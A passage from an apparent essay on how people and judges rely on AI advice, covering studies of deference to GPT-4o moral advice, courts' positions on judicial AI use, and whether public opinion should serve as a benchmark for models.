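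The lawyers were also unpaid, and one of them co-wrote the study. They wrote short summaries of a kind that lawyers seldom give clients. ChatGPT-4o's answers were shorter than the lawyers' but harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. People's high ratings of models' moral advice have the same limitation, but legal advice is easier to check because other lawyers could mark it against the statutes without knowing who wrote it.

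People can follow good advice for poor reasons, so the quality of the advice is only part of the question. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 after finding a buyer who will pay $300. In their first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. Some thought it came from ChatGPT, and others from Frederick Shields, who "holds a PhD in philosophy". Answers were about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale after selfish advice than after generous advice. The supposed author made no significant difference to the advice's influence, although participants rated Shields as more reliable.

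In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot for advice on other problems. The researchers had told the chatbot to give half of them useless advice. For example, it recommended interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. When the chatbot then gave sensible-sounding advice about the dilemma, it influenced this half about as much as the other half. In the third study, a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one without reasons, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

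Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge a model's answers one at a time and defer to those that seem good enough. This would be worrying even if models were experts because, as critics of deference to human experts also say, a person who defers doesn't learn to judge for herself. But the third study's result has another explanation. Most people already know why a promise to an uncle matters, so advice to keep it may be enough to remind them, even without reasons. Dilemmas with less obvious reasons would be a better test.

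The first two studies still suggest that people give little weight to an adviser's credentials or past performance. If so, proving that a model is or isn't an expert may do little to change how much people rely on it. Models that set out the considerations on both sides would leave more of the judgment to the user. Producing relevant considerations also seems to be what models do best, and users could benefit from it without having to trust the models' verdicts.

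### Helping judges

Many American judges already use AI. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that, of 112 federal judges surveyed in 2026, more than 60% had used an AI tool in their work at least once and about 22% used one daily or weekly. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, uses a tool to build timelines from court filings and suggest questions for lawyers. After he has decided a case in an area of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling.

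Courts have mostly accepted such help while insisting that judges make the decisions themselves. In February 2026, a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper about using AI in an election-law case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, the court quoted a senator's remark that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not think judges hand their judgment over to AI tools.

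In October 2026, the judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) describes the statement's approach as "cautious but positive", with AI supporting judicial decisions but not replacing them. Saxena's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026) reports that a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations that the parties had submitted. A judge at the conference Saxena covered said the ruling means that judges who sign AI-generated work unchecked can face discipline.

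A judge's authority comes from her appointment or election, and she has to answer for her decisions. A model could judge like an expert, and even be right more often than she is, and still lack that authority. But whether models judge like experts does affect which kinds of help they can safely give. If judges have a reliable sense of which facts matter, they can't apply it to a fact that a model leaves out of a timeline. Several of the models that Kilov and colleagues tested did worst at picking out what matters.

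If judges are good at some tasks and poor at others, models could be most useful where judges are poor. A judge might decide a case, have a model decide it from a file without the parties' personal details, and reconsider if the two decisions differed. She should decide first, because a model's figure for damages could anchor her own. Having a model draft the ruling afterwards, as Rodriguez sometimes does, avoids that danger but could hide a wrong decision, because a model that can argue either side fluently will write a justification even where a judge writing it herself would have struggled and perhaps realised her mistake.

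### The public as the benchmark

Even if experts judge better, one can make a democratic case for measuring models against ordinary people. A model may advise millions of people who never chose the philosophers or lawyers its developer consulted. In a democracy, people generally have a say in the rules they live under, and courts use juries to bring in ordinary people's judgment. On this view, a model that favoured ethicists' verdicts over the public's would impose the values of a small and unrepresentative profession.

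The samples researchers use don't fit this argument well. Snoswell and colleagues mention critics who consider benchmarks based on online workers illegitimate because those workers don't represent the people affected. A representative sample would meet that criticism, but researchers would still have to combine many people's answers into one, and the result can be inconsistent. Suppose three people agree that a newspaper may publish a secret only if the public needs to know it and no innocent person will suffer.

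| | Does the public need to know? | Will the innocent be safe? | May the newspaper publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model trained to match the majority on every question would give contradictory answers.

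Wording causes a similar difficulty, because on questions like the disease problem, the researcher's wording determines what counts as the public's view. Public debate can correct some of this, since people hear the other side and can change their minds, but survey participants usually answer alone and only once.

Democracies also leave many decisions to experts. Voters and their representatives choose to have judges interpret statutes, and a judge who decides a point of law by opinion poll isn't doing what they asked. The democratic argument is therefore strongest for questions of value that a community hasn't settled, such as how much weight an adviser should give to family loyalty. Snoswell and colleagues would let the users or community a model serves steer it on such questions, within reasonable limits. The argument is much weaker for questions such as whether a council can forbid a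 metal fence, because the public has already made the rule and a person asking for advice needs to know what the rule is.
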